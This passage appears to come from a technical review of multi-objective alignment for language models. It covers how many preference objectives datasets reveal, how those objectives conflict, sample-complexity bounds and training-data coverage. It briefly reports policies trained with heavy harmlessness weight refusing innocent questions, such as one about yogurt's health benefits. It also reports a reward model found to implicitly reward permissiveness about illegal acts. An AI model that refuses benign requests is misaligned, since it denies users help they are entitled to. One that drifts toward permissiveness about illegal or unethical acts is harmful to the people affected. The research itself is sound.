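Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for recurring differences, or features, between the two responses in each pair, such as the use of emojis. They used 32 features for each of seven datasets, with about four active in a typical pair. These features achieved 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. Adding more features mostly produced redundant ones and hardly improved the predictions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses a similar method, attributes much of the signal in six datasets to 5 to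 10 concepts.

One way to try to count a model's objectives is to add them one at a time and stop at the right point. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces one such procedure, Obj-Disco. It starts from a reward signal and a model's responses at successive points in training. In each round, a language model proposes objectives in words, and the procedure selects the one that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward. It keeps that objective only if other models can score responses consistently from the description and the average score follows a predictable trend during training.

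Obj-Disco stops when it has k objectives, and the user chooses k, so the final number isn't an estimate of how many distinct objectives there are. Policies trained on the discovered objectives still earned over 90 percent of the reward earned by policies trained on the original signal, so a short list can reproduce most of a reward model's effect. Estimating the number would require a different stopping rule, such as stopping when another objective no longer improves predictions for new responses. Someone would still have to decide how small an improvement to count.

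An objective that contributes little to the reward can still be important for safety. In one trial with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco found an objective of being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Its weight was 0.08, compared with 0.35 for giving specific and clear practical advice, so a rule that kept only the largest contributions could have dropped it.

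| Source | Result | What determined the number |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Strongest components mostly in the first 40, no gain beyond 100 | Performance on a handful of qualities |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 21 categories | Presence in at least 1 percent of the data |
| Movva and colleagues | 32 features per dataset, about 4 active per pair | Redundancy and ease of interpretation |
| Chen and colleagues | k objectives | The user's choice |

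The estimates measure different things, but they suggest that a few dozen dimensions account for most of what these datasets reveal about people's preferences. More objectives are possible, because a dataset can only reveal a preference for a quality that differs between the responses in its pairs, and a developer can always invent another distinct objective, such as never using the letter e. But a list of 200 ordinary wishes about responses probably contains many partial duplicates, so a model that satisfied all 200 would have satisfied fewer than 200 distinct objectives.

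### Evidence that objectives conflict

Developers write some of their objectives in a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by generating requests that force a choice between two values. In one example, a user requests a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50 percent, with no caveats. The response has to favor either following the user's instructions or serving the business well.

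The researchers sampled 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. For each pair, language models wrote a neutral request and two variants that each leaned toward one of the values. After filtering, more than 300,000 requests remained. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored or opposed each value. On more than 70,000 requests, the models diverged substantially.

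Divergence alone doesn't prove a conflict, because two models can give different answers that are both acceptable. The researchers therefore checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three judge models read the specification and voted on each response. The table shows how often all five responses passed and how often the judges flagged all five as violating the specification or as unclear.

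| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five passed | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests from the full set | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The 76.1 percent shows that the specification usually left room for an acceptable answer, even for requests designed to force a choice. But these percentages aren't rates of contradiction, because five failures don't prove that no response could have passed, and pairs of judges agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time. A response can also comply with the specification while satisfying only one of the two values in the request.

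The individual cases are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues found frequent tension between the principle "assume best intentions" and the restrictions on dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher but could also lead to harm, answering violates the restrictions and refusing violates the assumption of good intent. The specification didn't establish which should take priority, so the researchers concluded that there was no guarantee that any response could satisfy both.

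Such conflicts also affect the training data. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over which response counts as better. Movva and colleagues found opposite preferences about refusals in two widely used datasets. In LMArena, where users vote on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets may train the model on contradictory preferences.

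Objectives can be compatible even when the preference data contradict each other. The original labels on harmful examples in LMArena had made safety worse. When Movva and colleagues relabeled those examples, performance on a safety test rose by 37 percent with no loss of general performance.

Other signs of conflict are even weaker. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between the component weights for scientific rigor and for ordinary chat, and suggest that rigor may conflict with other preferences. But the weights came from different sets of examples, so they don't show that a single response can't be both rigorous and conversational. A drop in one objective during joint training doesn't prove conflict either, since it can happen without a strong one.

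### Conditions and priorities

Someone who thinks only data and compute set the limit can reply that many conflicts come from stating objectives too broadly. For example, brevity and thoroughness conflict if both apply to every request, but rarely if the model should be brief when the user wants a quick answer and thorough when the user asks for detail.

People's preferences do depend on context in this way. Vodrahalli and colleagues found almost no preference for humor in conversations about computer science, but humor mattered more in conversations about the arts and humanities. They suggest that even fewer categories may be enough within a single topic. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while annotators in HH-RLHF and another dataset, PRISM, disliked them.

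When objectives apply only under certain conditions, one response can have far fewer of them to meet. Suppose a developer has 32 independent objectives, each with a base pass rate of one half, but only four apply to each request. Passing all 32 requires 22.2 nats and about 4.3 billion samples per success, while passing only the four that apply requires 2.8 nats and 16 samples.

The model still has to learn all 32, and the conditions may lengthen the list. For example, "Be brief" becomes one rule for quick questions and another for detailed ones, and the model also has to recognize which kind it is answering. Conditions therefore lower N if it counts the objectives the model must satisfy together, but can raise N if it counts all the objectives the model must learn.

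Conditions don't help when both objectives apply to the same request, as with the researcher who asks for dangerous information. Zhang and colleagues recommend more precise definitions, more examples and explicit coverage of edge cases. A developer could, for instance, tell the model to assume good intentions except when a request concerns a listed hazard. This removes the contradiction by narrowing one objective. The argument about the best minimum still holds, because it covers adding an objective while leaving the others unchanged.

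Ranking the objectives by priority always settles the conflict, but it can do so badly. If brevity ranks strictly above completeness, the best of the three replies is A, the single line, because even a tiny gain in brevity outweighs any loss of completeness. Setting a pass mark for the higher-priority objective avoids this. If the best reply is instead the most complete one that scores at least 0.5 on brevity, C wins with (0.6, 0.6).

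Ranking two conflicting objectives doesn't make the model satisfy the lower-ranked one. If the standards are 0.7 for completeness and 0.5 for brevity, none of the three replies meets both, so the model satisfies only one objective. C would satisfy both if the developer weakened the second objective to "be as complete as brevity allows".

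## How much data each further objective needs in theory

When objectives are compatible, or a developer has ranked them, each additional one can still require more data. Theorists have studied how much more in simplified learning problems, and their answers differ mainly because they assume the learner starts with different knowledge. A learner that can already score any response on every objective only has to learn to act on those scores, while one that doesn't yet know what people mean by honesty or brevity also has to learn what each objective means.

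### Acting on objectives that are already known

Wang studied trade-off coverage for a learner that is given the exact rewards but not told how its surroundings will respond. Suppose a program tutors the student over several turns. At each turn the session is in one of S states, such as "the draft is too long", and the program picks one of A actions, such as suggesting a cut. The student's reaction moves the session to a new state, with probabilities the program isn't given. Each of the m objectives (N in earlier sections) assigns each state-action pair a known reward from 0 to 1.

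A reward t turns ahead has weight γᵗ, where γ is below one, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every turn therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon, H. If γ is 0.99, H is 100, so very roughly the next hundred turns matter.

The learner gathers data from a simulator. It chooses a state and an action, and the simulator returns one possible next state. Once it stops, its policy for every weighting must be within ε of the best, from any starting state. Wang proves that succeeding with a probability of at least 75 percent takes roughly this many simulator queries:

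(SAH³/ε²) · min{S, log(em)}

The logarithm is natural, and e is about 2.718. The formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε. Apart from these omitted factors, one procedure succeeds with this many queries, and no procedure can succeed with far fewer in the worst case.

The first part, SAH³/ε², is the cost of learning to act on a single reward. It grows with the number of pairs to sample and with the horizon, and halving the tolerance ε quadruples it. The number of objectives affects only the last factor. If there are more than 15 states, that factor takes these values:

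| Objectives (m) | Data needed, relative to one objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.8 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 objectives multiplies the data needed by about 2.4. The eleventh objective adds about 3 percent, and the 1,001st adds about 0.01 percent. With 20 states, the data requirement stops growing at around 178 million objectives, because the learner then has enough data to plan well for any reward.

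The constant in Wang's proof is over a million, so the formula shows how the sample size grows but isn't a practical estimate of it. The proof also builds on work dated September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

That earlier work, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), covers a learner that needs a near-optimal policy for each reward on a finite list, but not for mixtures of them. Training separately on each of M rewards would multiply the data by M, but Chen and Zhang prove that a factor of log M is enough, up to smaller logarithmic terms. Their algorithm keeps a single model of how the environment responds and updates it with data gathered while pursuing any of the rewards. It also makes an optimistic and a cautious estimate of performance on each reward, and spends more time on the rewards where the two estimates differ most.

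Wang's result is stronger in one respect, because it also covers every mixture of the rewards and the data still grow only logarithmically.

### Why nearby preference vectors share data

Each query helps the tutoring program predict how the student will react, which is useful however the objectives are weighted. More objectives still require more data because the program has more policies to get right at once. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as data accumulate, so the data needed to keep the total risk the same grow with the logarithm of the number of estimates. Each tenfold increase in the number of estimates requires the same additional amount of data.

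The learner doesn't need a separate estimate for each of the infinitely many preference vectors. Moving from weights of 50 and 50 percent to 51 and 49 percent changes the reward at any turn by at most 0.01, and the total over H turns by at most 0.01H, so a policy that is good for one vector is nearly as good for the other. The learner can therefore prepare for a finite set of representative vectors and use the closest one.

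The simplest such set is an evenly spaced grid. Its size grows exponentially with the number of objectives, m, so the logarithm of its size grows linearly, and this method would give a factor of m.

Wang uses a much smaller set, based on the same principle as an opinion poll. A poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Here, the draws are objectives, each picked at random with a probability equal to its weight, and their rewards are averaged. With 500 pairs of state and action, the average for some list of 381 draws is within 0.1 of the weighted reward on every pair, however many objectives there are. With m objectives, there are at most m³⁸¹ such lists. The logarithm of that number is 381 · log m, so the number of objectives enters only through its logarithm.

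A closer match needs many more draws, and using only the finest approximation would multiply the data needed by about H²/ε². Wang avoids this by starting with a rough approximation and adding successively finer corrections, a technique known as chaining. Each finer level has more possible corrections, but they are smaller and vary less, so each takes less data to estimate, which balances the increase in their number.

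To prove that logarithmic growth is unavoidable, Wang constructs a case in which an action leads to one of d outcomes with unknown probabilities. There are 2ᵈ objectives, each rewarding a different subset of the outcomes. A learner that chooses well for all of them must have learned the d probabilities, so the data must grow with d, the base-2 logarithm of the number of objectives.

### An earlier bound with linear growth

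Before these results, the known cost was much higher. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, considered cases such as a self-driving car whose future passengers will each weigh comfort and speed differently. The car's developers have to collect data before they know those preferences. Wu and colleagues proved that roughly

(SAH³/ε²) · min{m, S}

episodes are enough, where an episode is one complete run of H steps. With more than 1,000 states, going from 10 to 1,000 objectives multiplies this by 100, compared with 2.4 in Wang's formula. The two formulas count different things, episodes and single simulator queries, so only their growth with m is comparable.

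Wu and colleagues also presented a lower bound with the same factor, min{m, S}. If correct, it would mean that data must grow in proportion to the number of objectives until that number reaches the number of states. Wang found a gap in the proof. The proof relies on a case in which every action leads to one of m outcomes, each with a probability within ε/m of 1/m, and each objective rewards one outcome. In this case, the learner supposedly needs a lot of data to tell good actions from bad ones.

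But the weights on the objectives sum to one, so the weighted rewards of any two actions differ by at most 2ε/m. The proof requires the learner to come within ε/12 of the best action. With 24 or more objectives, every action is that close, so a learner would succeed without any data.

The gap removes the argument that linear growth is necessary, but the upper bound still shows that this many episodes are enough. Wang's own result doesn't establish that the same rate holds for a learner that can only run complete episodes, because his simulator lets the learner choose any starting state.

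### Learning what the objectives are

Every result so far assumes that the learner can look up the correct reward. If it has to learn the objectives from people's judgments instead, a counting argument gives the minimum number of comparisons it needs. Suppose each objective could be any of a million rules for judging responses, and knowing one objective gives no clue about the others. A comparison between two responses has two possible results, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Identifying one rule among a million therefore takes at least 20 comparisons, and identifying m rules takes at least about 20m, or about 200 for ten objectives and 20,000 for 1,000.

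Each objective needs more comparisons when people judge inconsistently. If the better response leads by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, people choose it 73 percent of the time. Each comparison then provides at most 0.16 bits of information instead of one bit, so each objective needs at least 125 comparisons. The total is still proportional to m. Labelers can judge the same pair of responses on many objectives, which reduces the number of responses needed, but they still have to judge each objective separately.

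The number of comparisons grows linearly only because these objectives are unrelated. If the learner knows that an objective duplicates an earlier one, it needs no further comparisons, and a partial duplicate needs fewer than an unrelated objective. Pretraining can also reduce the number needed for each objective. A model that has read a great deal about honesty might have only 16 plausible interpretations of the word, and four consistent comparisons could settle which one the developer means. The rest of the information comes from the pretraining data, which the developer doesn't have to collect again for each objective. A thousand unrelated objectives that each needed four comparisons would still take a hundred times as many as ten.

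### When objectives share what they teach

Multi-distribution learning theory measures how much sharing across data sources can reduce the data needed. A learner must find one rule that works for k sources of labeled examples. For preference objectives, each source could be responses that people have marked as passing or failing on one objective. The rule's score is its error rate on the source where it does worst, and this must be within ε of the best score of any rule in a given class.

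The VC dimension d measures the difficulty of the class. It is the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Learning from one source takes about d/ε² examples. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) explains that drawing equally from all k sources multiplies this total by k. But *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) proves that about (d + k)/ε² examples are nearly enough.

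Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is 0.1. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the totals are:

| Sources (k) | Equal sampling, kd/ε² | Adaptive sampling, (d + k)/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 200,000 |

A further source needs 100 examples under adaptive sampling, compared with 100,000 for learning from it separately. An algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) shows why so few are needed. In each round, the learner trains a rule on a mixture of the sources, then tests it on a small fresh batch from every source. It then gives the sources with the most errors more weight in the next round's mixture. All the sources share the larger set of training examples, and only the small test batches have to come from each source separately.

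However, this saving depends on d staying the same as the developer adds sources. A single rule can judge many objectives if its input includes a description of the objective along with the response, but unrelated objectives require a richer class of rules. If each of m objectives needs a class of dimension d₀ and learning one doesn't help with the others, the combined dimension is m · d₀. The total is then about m · d₀/ε² examples, the same as training on each objective separately. An additional objective therefore needs between about 1/ε² examples, if the existing class already contains a rule that handles it, and d₀/ε², if it has nothing in common with the others.

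A learner can also succeed in this theory when the objectives are incompatible. Suppose two sources label the same responses in opposite ways and the rule doesn't take the source as an input. Its error rates on the two sources add up to 100 percent, so the best possible rule is wrong half the time on each. A learner that finds this rule fully meets the guarantee.

### Reaching agreement about objectives

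Nayebi studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree about a set of objectives. The results here come from the published version of his paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Its title and bounds differ from those of the first version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, which he released in February 2025.

His framework has M objectives, and N now counts agents. Each objective assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each of up to D possible situations. Each agent starts with some private information and its own beliefs about which situation is the true one. The agents take turns announcing the score they currently expect, and the others update their beliefs. For example, two labelers and a model might each estimate how honest a set of responses is. The agents agree when, on every objective, any two agents' estimates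 differ by at most ε with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi compares these announcements to the preference choices, ratings and safety flags that developers collect in practice.

He proves that in some cases, whatever method the agents use, they must exchange at least a constant times

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Going from 10 to 1,000 objectives multiplies this minimum by 100. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agents lack information about each other's beliefs and can only get it by communicating. The bound is for the worst case, so agents discussing overlapping objectives could need less.

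For some methods, the minimum number of bits is higher. It becomes M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) when each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first work out a common starting point in a particular way. Here ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. Each objective then needs more bits if the agents disagree strongly at the start or have many situations to consider.

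Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, after at most a constant times

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term pays for finding common starting beliefs, and the second for bringing the estimates together from there. The M³ arises because the agents have to repeat the process for each objective and also need a smaller chance of failure on each one. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, they allow only δ/M per objective, and since the cost depends on the square of that number, this adds a factor of M². The bound is the same if the agents only announce "low", "medium" or "high".

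Going from 10 to 1,000 objectives multiplies the second term by a million, while the general minimum rises a hundredfold. The true growth could be anywhere between linear and cubic, so Nayebi's proofs support at least linear growth for unrelated objectives but not an exact rate.

He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should aim for agreement on a short list. This follows only if the full list is astronomically long, for example if it has as many objectives as there are possible situations. Linear growth alone doesn't make a thousand objectives impractical. And even if the agents all agreed that a model's responses score 0.2 for honesty, the model would still have to learn to produce more honest ones.

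### How the results fit together

The results are consistent because they measure the cost of different kinds of knowledge.

| Source | What the learner lacks | Growth with the number of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | How its surroundings respond | Logarithmic, up to a maximum factor of S |
| Wu and colleagues | How its surroundings respond | At most linear, up to a maximum factor of S |
| *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* | One rule that suits every source | A small fixed cost for each source, if d stays the same |
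| Nayebi | Other agents' beliefs about each objective | At least linear in the worst case |

A learner that starts without either kind of knowledge needs data for both. Suppose it needs 1,000 human judgments to learn each objective, and 100,000 samples of experience to learn to act on one. If the number of samples grows as in Wang's formula, ten objectives need 10,000 judgments and about 330,000 samples, while a thousand objectives need a million judgments and about 790,000 samples. Judgments make up 3 percent of the total with ten objectives and 56 percent with a thousand. Their share keeps growing as the developer adds objectives, and they are usually more expensive than samples because people have to provide them.

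Under Wang's formula, a learner with enough data for 10 objectives could handle about 270 with twice as much, but only 20 if each objective needs a fixed amount of data. Neither kind of growth sets a maximum number of objectives, so both are compatible with the claim that data are the practical limit. But if the objectives are distinct and the model has to learn them from people, the part that grows linearly eventually makes up most of the data needed.

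### Assumptions that fail for language models

Wang's formula assumes that the learner can sample every state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so no developer could sample them all. Language models generalize from texts they have seen to similar ones, which the formula doesn't take into account. They may therefore need far less data than it suggests, but the proof doesn't show that the amount would still grow logarithmically.

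The formula also counts the data needed to learn how a model's surroundings respond to its actions, which a language model often doesn't have to learn. When it writes a single response, the effect of each choice is already known, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. If the rewards were also known, finding the best response would take computation but no further data. The uncertainty Wang studies matters more in long conversations or when the model uses outside tools, because the responses of people and tools are harder to predict.

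In practice, developers estimate the rewards with reward models, and more experience of the environment doesn't correct a mistaken estimate. If each estimated reward could be off by 0.05 at every step and H is 100, a policy that is perfect for the estimated rewards could fall as much as 10 points short of the best policy for the true ones, on a scale where the maximum is 100. Only better information about the objectives would reduce this error. That information depends on the labels in the training data, and it is the part of the data requirement that grows linearly.

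Finally, Wang considers only weighted sums of rewards. Wu and colleagues' bound also covers other ways of combining scores at each step, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the weights, but that bound has a factor of min{m, S}.

Joint satisfaction sets a standard for each objective instead of a weight. If the rewards and standards are known and never change, "passes all m standards" is a single pass-or-fail reward, so learning to act on it takes no more samples than any other single reward, however many standards there are. For breadth, the learner needs a policy for every selection a user might make. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three objectives from a stock of 200, and each selection gives one pass-or-fail reward. Chen and Zhang's bound for a list of that length has a factor of about 14, compared with 6.3 in Wang's formula for all weighted sums of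 the same 200 objectives. If users could choose any number of the 200, the factor would rise to about 139. It would then be proportional to the size of the stock, at about 0.69 per objective, so the bound would grow linearly with the stock even if the learner knew every objective exactly.

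## What the training data must cover

Sample bounds give the number of training examples needed but don't specify what they should contain. Data coverage is the extent to which the examples include the objectives, combinations of objectives and weightings that users will later ask for. A dataset can cover one of these but not another, so a developer has to check each separately.

| Kind of coverage | What the examples need to include | How to check it |
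|---|---|---|
| Single objectives | Responses that clearly differ on each objective, across many kinds of prompt | Count the pairs with a clear difference on each objective, topic by topic |
| Combinations | Responses that do well on several objectives at once | Count the examples of each combination, then test the model on combinations it never saw |
| Weightings | Preference vectors from every part of the range | At each point on a grid, compare the model with a policy trained for that weighting alone |

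Breadth depends mostly on single objectives, joint satisfaction on combinations, and trade-off coverage on weightings.

### Single objectives

A pair of responses labeled for brevity provides little information about brevity if both are about the same length. The differences also have to appear in the right kinds of prompts. Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, a method for training on percentages in the prompt, found this second problem in a harmlessness reward model trained on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had most of the weight, policies trained against this reward model refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model gave the refusals high scores. Another harmlessness model, not used in the training, gave them low scores.

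This may be because the reward model had learned mostly from prompts where refusing was the right choice. Adding good answers to innocent questions would correct that, but adding more comparisons of the same kind would not. A developer therefore has to check the training data topic by topic. With 200 objectives, 20 kinds of prompt and 25 clear pairs for each combination of the two, a developer needs up to 100,000 labeled differences.

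### Janus: many values, four at a time

Developers can widen coverage cheaply by having a language model write the examples. In an early large attempt at this, *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained Janus, a model with 7 billion parameters, to follow preferences stated in the system message, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behavior.

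One training set was built from 66,000 instructions in existing preference datasets and 107 handwritten example values under four headings: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo generated three new sets of values, each covering all four headings. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote a response to match. One instruction was to write a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. One of its system messages specified code straight away, for a reader who knows basic programming, with more than one solution and attention to the ethics of coding.

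The finished dataset has 197,000 system messages and nearly 800,000 distinct values, or about four new values per message, so hardly any description appears twice. The total therefore counts wordings rather than objectives. Under conciseness, for example, one value is a preference for a brief and straightforward explanation, and another is a preference for code examples that get straight to the point. The researchers found little overlap in wording between the values for each instruction, but differently worded values can describe the same objective. If a few dozen dimensions account for most of what people's choices reveal, the dataset probably has far fewer than 800,000 distinct objectives.

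Lee and colleagues tested Janus on 921 system messages that weren't in its training data. Human judges preferred Janus's response, or called a tie between two good responses, in 75.2 percent of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4 percent with GPT-4. The test messages shared little wording with the training messages, but GPT-4 Turbo had written both sets under the same four headings. The results therefore show that Janus could follow new values of the same kind as those in its training data.

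The researchers also trained a version on a third of the data, with one system message per instruction instead of three. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 Turbo gave it an average of 4.14, compared with 4.17 for the full data. Both datasets included all 66,000 instructions, and the smaller one still had roughly 266,000 values, so the comparison doesn't show how few values would be enough. Removing the system messages but keeping the responses written for them lowered the average to 4.01. Stating the values alongside each response therefore affected the average more than tripling the number of values did.

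Janus is evidence that one model can follow a wide range of preferences across different messages. Each message combines only about four values, so the results don't show that one response can satisfy thousands of preferences. The scores don't measure whether a response satisfies even four together, because the judge rated each heading separately and the researchers averaged the ratings.

GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the training data, already had difficulty following four values at once. Annotators who reviewed the test's reference answers found that 23.7 percent followed the user's instruction but not the system message. The training responses were written in much the same way, so many of them probably fail to show the values they were meant to teach.

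Later datasets focus more on showing each set of preferences in several situations. *Drift* (2025) points out that each persona (an imagined user with fixed preferences) in the Janus data comes with only one question and three answers. For its own dataset, GPT-4 scored answers to many questions from the point of view of each of ten personas. *FSPO* (2025) also uses invented personas, with preferences meant to be varied and structured. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces PersonaAtlas, which has about 2,000 personas and more than 10,000 conversations, or roughly five per persona. These datasets cover individual users better, but training on a persona with four preferences still doesn't give a model practice in satisfying twenty.

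### Why pairs rarely show every objective at once

Most preference data consist of pairs. Suppose a labeler compares two random responses on N independent objectives, with no ties. The first response wins on every objective with probability (1/2)^N, and so does the second. The chance that either of them wins on everything is

2 · (1/2)^N = 2^(1−N)

If the objectives favor responses independently, one response in a pair is better on all of them 25 percent of the time with three objectives and 0.2 percent of the time with ten. In a dataset of 160,000 pairs, about the size of HH-RLHF, that would be around 310 pairs with ten objectives.

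Positive correlation makes the problem less severe, because a response that wins on one objective tends to win on the others. If the differences in score follow bell curves centered on zero and every two objectives have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one of two responses wins on all N objectives is 2/(N + 1).

| Objectives | One response wins on all, independent objectives | One response wins on all, correlation of 0.5 |
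|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 9.5% |

MetaAligner can learn from pairs without an overall winner because it lists the objectives on which each response is better. But with ten independent objectives, the longer of the two lists would contain only about six on average, so the corrector would almost never train on improving all ten together.

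Correlations can also be negative, which makes overall winners rarer still. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order, which would happen half the time if the objectives were independent. The harmlessness and helpfulness models gave the same order for only 26 percent of pairs, both on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests. For humor and helpfulness, the figures were 38 and 36 percent.

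With three objectives and no ties, either all three agree on the better response or exactly two do, so the rate at which all three agree can be calculated from the pairwise agreement rates. If harmlessness and humor agreed half the time on BeaverTails, one response would be better on all three objectives in about 6 percent of pairs, instead of 25 percent.

The response preferred overall can still fall short of the standard for every objective. Training a model to satisfy all the objectives together therefore requires examples that are good on all of them, and developers usually have to search for these or create them.

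### Finding the missing examples

A developer can find more overall winners by generating more responses to each prompt. Thirty-three responses make 528 pairs, and with ten independent objectives, about one of those pairs will have an overall winner on average. Reward models can easily produce the 330 scores this requires, but it would be a lot of work for people. With 20 objectives, the developer would need about 1,025 responses per prompt for the same average.

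*ParetoHqD* instead selects the best examples from an existing dataset. In HH-RLHF, many responses have middling scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, but few score high on both. A model that trains on everything mostly learns from the middling ones. The method therefore keeps only examples near the Pareto front:

1. It finds the examples that no other example dominates and sets them aside. It then does the same with the remaining examples, layer by layer, until it has at least 550.
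2. For each of 11 weightings, it draws a line through the space of scores to represent that trade-off, picks the 100 examples closest to the line, and fine-tunes a model on them.
3. Three of these models answer 10,000 more prompts. The method filters their responses in the same way and trains each of the 11 models again on 50 of them.

With harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, 7 percent of responses from the *ParetoHqD* models were repetitive or nearly empty, compared with 42 percent for Rewards-in-Context, which learns from the whole dataset. *ParetoHqD* also had the higher hypervolume (0.75 against 0.63), a measure of how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies dominates.

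In a further comparison, the researchers selected 100 examples for each weighting by weighted sum instead of by distance from a line. After the first round of training, 6.7 percent of responses were repetitive or nearly empty, close to the 6.1 percent with the line. Training on a small set of high-scoring examples therefore seems to have prevented most of these failures, while the line mainly helped the models cover a wider range of trade-offs.

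The selection has a weakness even with two objectives. It compares scores across prompts, but a reward model trained on comparisons learns only how responses to the same prompt differ. An example can reach the front because its prompt tends to get high scores, even if the response is not unusually good.

The filter also becomes less selective as the number of objectives grows. Among 160,000 examples with independent scores, about 13 would be undominated on two objectives and about 80 on three, the most that *ParetoHqD* used. With ten objectives, about 34,000 would be undominated, or a fifth of the dataset, and most of those would pass the filter because they score very well on a few objectives rather than well on all ten.

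### Building examples with more than ten requirements

Developers can also start with a response and identify the constraints it already meets. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to create training examples with more than ten constraints each. They report that earlier datasets had at most ten per example, and usually three to five.

The researchers began with an existing collection of instructions and responses. Nine programs extracted properties that a rule can check, such as the number of paragraphs or the use of a keyword. Language models then proposed qualities that require judgment, such as formality or politeness, and discarded any that the response didn't have. If these checks are right, the remaining constraints must be compatible for that prompt, because one response meets them all. The researchers therefore don't have to wait for a rare response that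 wins on every objective.

Language models then chose a coherent subset of the constraints and worked them into the instruction. Several models answered the new instruction, and a vote selected the best answer. This last step weakens the guarantee, because the new answer may break a constraint that the original one met. The resulting dataset has 30,000 examples and 19 types of constraint.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on these examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Their test has four levels, each with more constraints than the last. The table shows how often a response met every constraint.

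| Training data and method | Llama 3.1 8B, lowest level | Llama 3.1 8B, highest level | Qwen2.5 7B, lowest level | Qwen2.5 7B, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 19.5% | 2.0% | 19.5% | 1.0% |
| RECAST | 18.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| RECAST and reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |

Training on longer lists improved results on the longest lists but not on the shortest, as one would expect if the earlier data had lacked examples of large combinations. But the gains are small in absolute terms. Nearly all the published figures are multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 prompts per level, so a rise from 2 to 6.5 percent would mean going from 4 prompts to 13.

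The low totals come mainly from constraints that a rule can check. Preference objectives are more like the constraints that require judgment. At the highest level, Llama met all the constraints requiring judgment in 42 percent of cases after training on the original collection, 52 percent after RECAST and 53 percent after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o made these judgments, and if it was lenient, all three figures are too high.

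The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of longer constraint lists, because RECAST also replaced the original responses with answers chosen by vote. A fairer comparison would keep the new answers and remove some of the constraints from the instructions. The reinforcement learning rewarded the share of constraints met, so a response that broke one constraint out of ten still got a reward of 0.9. A reward only for meeting all ten would match joint satisfaction more closely, but early in training almost every response would get zero and the model would have little to learn from.

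### Choosing which weightings to train on

If weights are set in steps of 10 percent, two objectives have 11 possible weightings, three have 66, and ten have 92,378. The training data don't need to include every weighting, since nearby ones call for similar responses. But the developer still has to decide which parts of the range to sample most often.

Lee and colleagues found that the best way to sample preference weightings depends on the objectives. They drew the weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that sum to one and can be set to favor balanced weightings, favor extreme ones, or treat all of them equally. Favoring balanced weightings worked best of the three for harmlessness with helpfulness, but worst for humor with helpfulness. A developer cannot reliably tell before training which setting will work best.

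MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution during training. An adversary, which here is a procedure that looks for the weightings the model handles worst, works against the model in each round:

1. The model answers eight prompts with weightings drawn from the current distribution, and reward models score the answers.
2. The adversary adjusts the distribution so that weightings with low scores become more likely.
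3. The model trains on 64 prompts with weightings drawn from the new distribution.

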